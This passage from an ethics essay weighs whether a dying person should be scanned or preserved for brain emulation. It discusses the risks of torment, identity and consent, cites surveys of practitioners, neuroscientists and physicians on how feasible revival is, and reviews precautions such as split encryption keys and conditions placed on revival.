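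These results suggest that every theory of how to treat tiny probabilities has uncomfortable implications, so such probabilities are a poor basis for either refusing or accepting a scan. But the chance of losing control of a file may not be tiny. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that a stranger gets hold of it over several centuries, and a 1 in 100 chance that the stranger is cruel, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Those figures are invented, but they don't seem unreasonably high, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million years of torment is a serious worry even for someone who rejects fanaticism.

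### Whether the risk is to oneself

Adults may take grave risks with their own lives, such as climbing a dangerous mountain or, if they are dying, trying an unproven drug. If the copy will be the same person who chose to be uploaded, the choice is largely hers, and she has survival to gain. But death limits how long a climber can suffer, and an uploaded person might have no such limit, so our tolerance of ordinary risks doesn't show that we should tolerate this one.

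If the copy will be somebody else, the woman gains no extra life from the scan, and she exposes another person to the danger. The closest comparison is having a child, who also can't agree beforehand and might have a terrible life. Most people think parents may take that chance if the child will probably live well and they intend to look after it. But a woman who dies in the scanner can't look after her copy. Unlike a child, the copy also has no natural lifespan, and a thief could duplicate it.

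Uncertainty about identity makes the scan less attractive. If the woman thinks there is an even chance the copy will be her, she should count her survival at half its value. The copy's torment would be equally bad whoever the copy was, so her uncertainty does not weaken the moral reason not to risk it. The copy's happiness would also count either way, but many people think we have a stronger duty to avoid creating miserable people than to create happy ones.

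McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, observe that people who believe the emulation would be them may be more afraid of running on a system controlled by someone with other interests. They also report that supporters of emulation disagree about whether each new branch is immediately a distinct person. If it is, the woman may be able to accept the risk for her first copy, but not for the thousand a thief might make from it.

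None of this entitles other people to decide for her. If we applied the expected-harm argument to everyone, we would have to destroy preserved brains against their owners' wishes to save them from possible torment. That would take away their only chance of revival because we disliked a risk they had chosen to take. The case of a dying child whose parents want to preserve her is harder, because they would be choosing for her between certain death and a danger she can't understand.

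### What the surveys say about revival

McKenzie and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 46 people who work in biostasis, mostly in research or clinical care, and 22 replied. Fourteen expected emulation to be the first method of revival to arrive. On average, respondents gave emulation a 62 per cent chance of working for people preserved by 2025, compared with 53 per cent for *molecular nanotechnology* (machines that would rebuild the brain molecule by molecule) and 23 per cent for repairing the existing cells. Sixteen of the 22 at least leaned towards the view that emulation would be genuine revival, and five leaned against it. Philosophers are less confident about survival in the similar case of teletransportation. In a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40.1 per cent regarded it as death and 35.2 per cent as survival.

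People outside the field are more doubtful about the science. In *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie asked neuroscientists whether a preserved brain could in theory yield an emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory behaviour. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), the same researchers asked doctors about revival in general rather than emulation in particular.

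| Group | Date | Replies | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biostasis practitioners | April–June 2025 | 22 | will emulation ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025? | mean 62 per cent |
| Neuroscientists | August–October 2024 | 312 | could a preserved brain in theory yield an emulation? | median 40 per cent |
| US physicians | October 2025 | 334 | would a brain preserved within minutes keep enough information for possible revival? | median 25.5 per cent |

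Among the physicians, 27.9 per cent found some form of revival plausible and 47 per cent found it implausible. Their figure of 25.5 per cent applies to an ideal case, in which scans and biopsies show the brain intact down to its synapses. The neuroscientists' median rose to 62 per cent when the case also included recordings from the living brain.

All three samples have weaknesses. The practitioners chose to work in biostasis, and some earn their living from it. Only 7 to 12 per cent of the invited neuroscientists replied. Two of the three researchers who ran the neuroscientist and physician surveys work in biostasis. The practitioners were also told to assume that the storage organisations had survived and to set aside whether revival was desirable, so the 62 per cent leaves out bankruptcy and most of the other dangers discussed here.

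Even perfect estimates of feasibility would not tell the woman whether to sign up. If emulation never works, she gets neither the good years nor the torment, so halving the chance that it works halves both the expected benefit and the expected harm. How people would treat her after revival matters more, and these estimates don't cover it. The likely date also affects her treatment. The median neuroscientist expected the first human emulation around 2125, and a storage company with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long.

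### Precautions and their limits

Encryption protects a stored file from a thief who doesn't have the key. Giving the key to one person is dangerous, but a standard technique divides it into five shares, any three of which will open the file. If each trustee has a 5 per cent chance of betraying the uploaded person and a 10 per cent chance of losing their share, the chance that at least three betray her is about 0.1 per cent, and that at least three lose their shares about 0.9 per cent. These figures assume the trustees act independently, but a hostile government could arrest all five. A thief could also keep the encrypted file until somebody found a way to break the code. With most systems, the operator also has to decrypt the mind to run it.

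A preserved brain can't be encrypted. Anyone with the brain and a good enough scanner can make the file, so until the file exists the woman depends on locks, laws and the people guarding the building.

She could also leave conditions on her revival, such as allowing it only where the law treats copies as people and guarantees them an exit, or only in a biological body. Most of the practitioners thought nanotechnology, if anyone develops it, would be compatible with current methods of preservation, so insisting on a body needn't rule out revival. But a thief would ignore such conditions, and a court a century from now might not enforce a dead woman's instructions against the company that owns the storage tanks. Very strict conditions could also leave her in storage forever, even in a world that would have treated her well.

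The most reliable precaution is to refuse storage, which leaves no file or preserved brain for anyone to misuse. A person who is already an emulation could refuse backups, but she would then die if the hardware failed, and she could never be sure that the operator hadn't secretly kept one. Refusing a scan also means giving up any good it might have brought. A healthy person loses little by waiting to see whether the law will protect copies. Someone who is dying can postpone the scan only by being preserved, which leaves other people to decide when scanning is safe.
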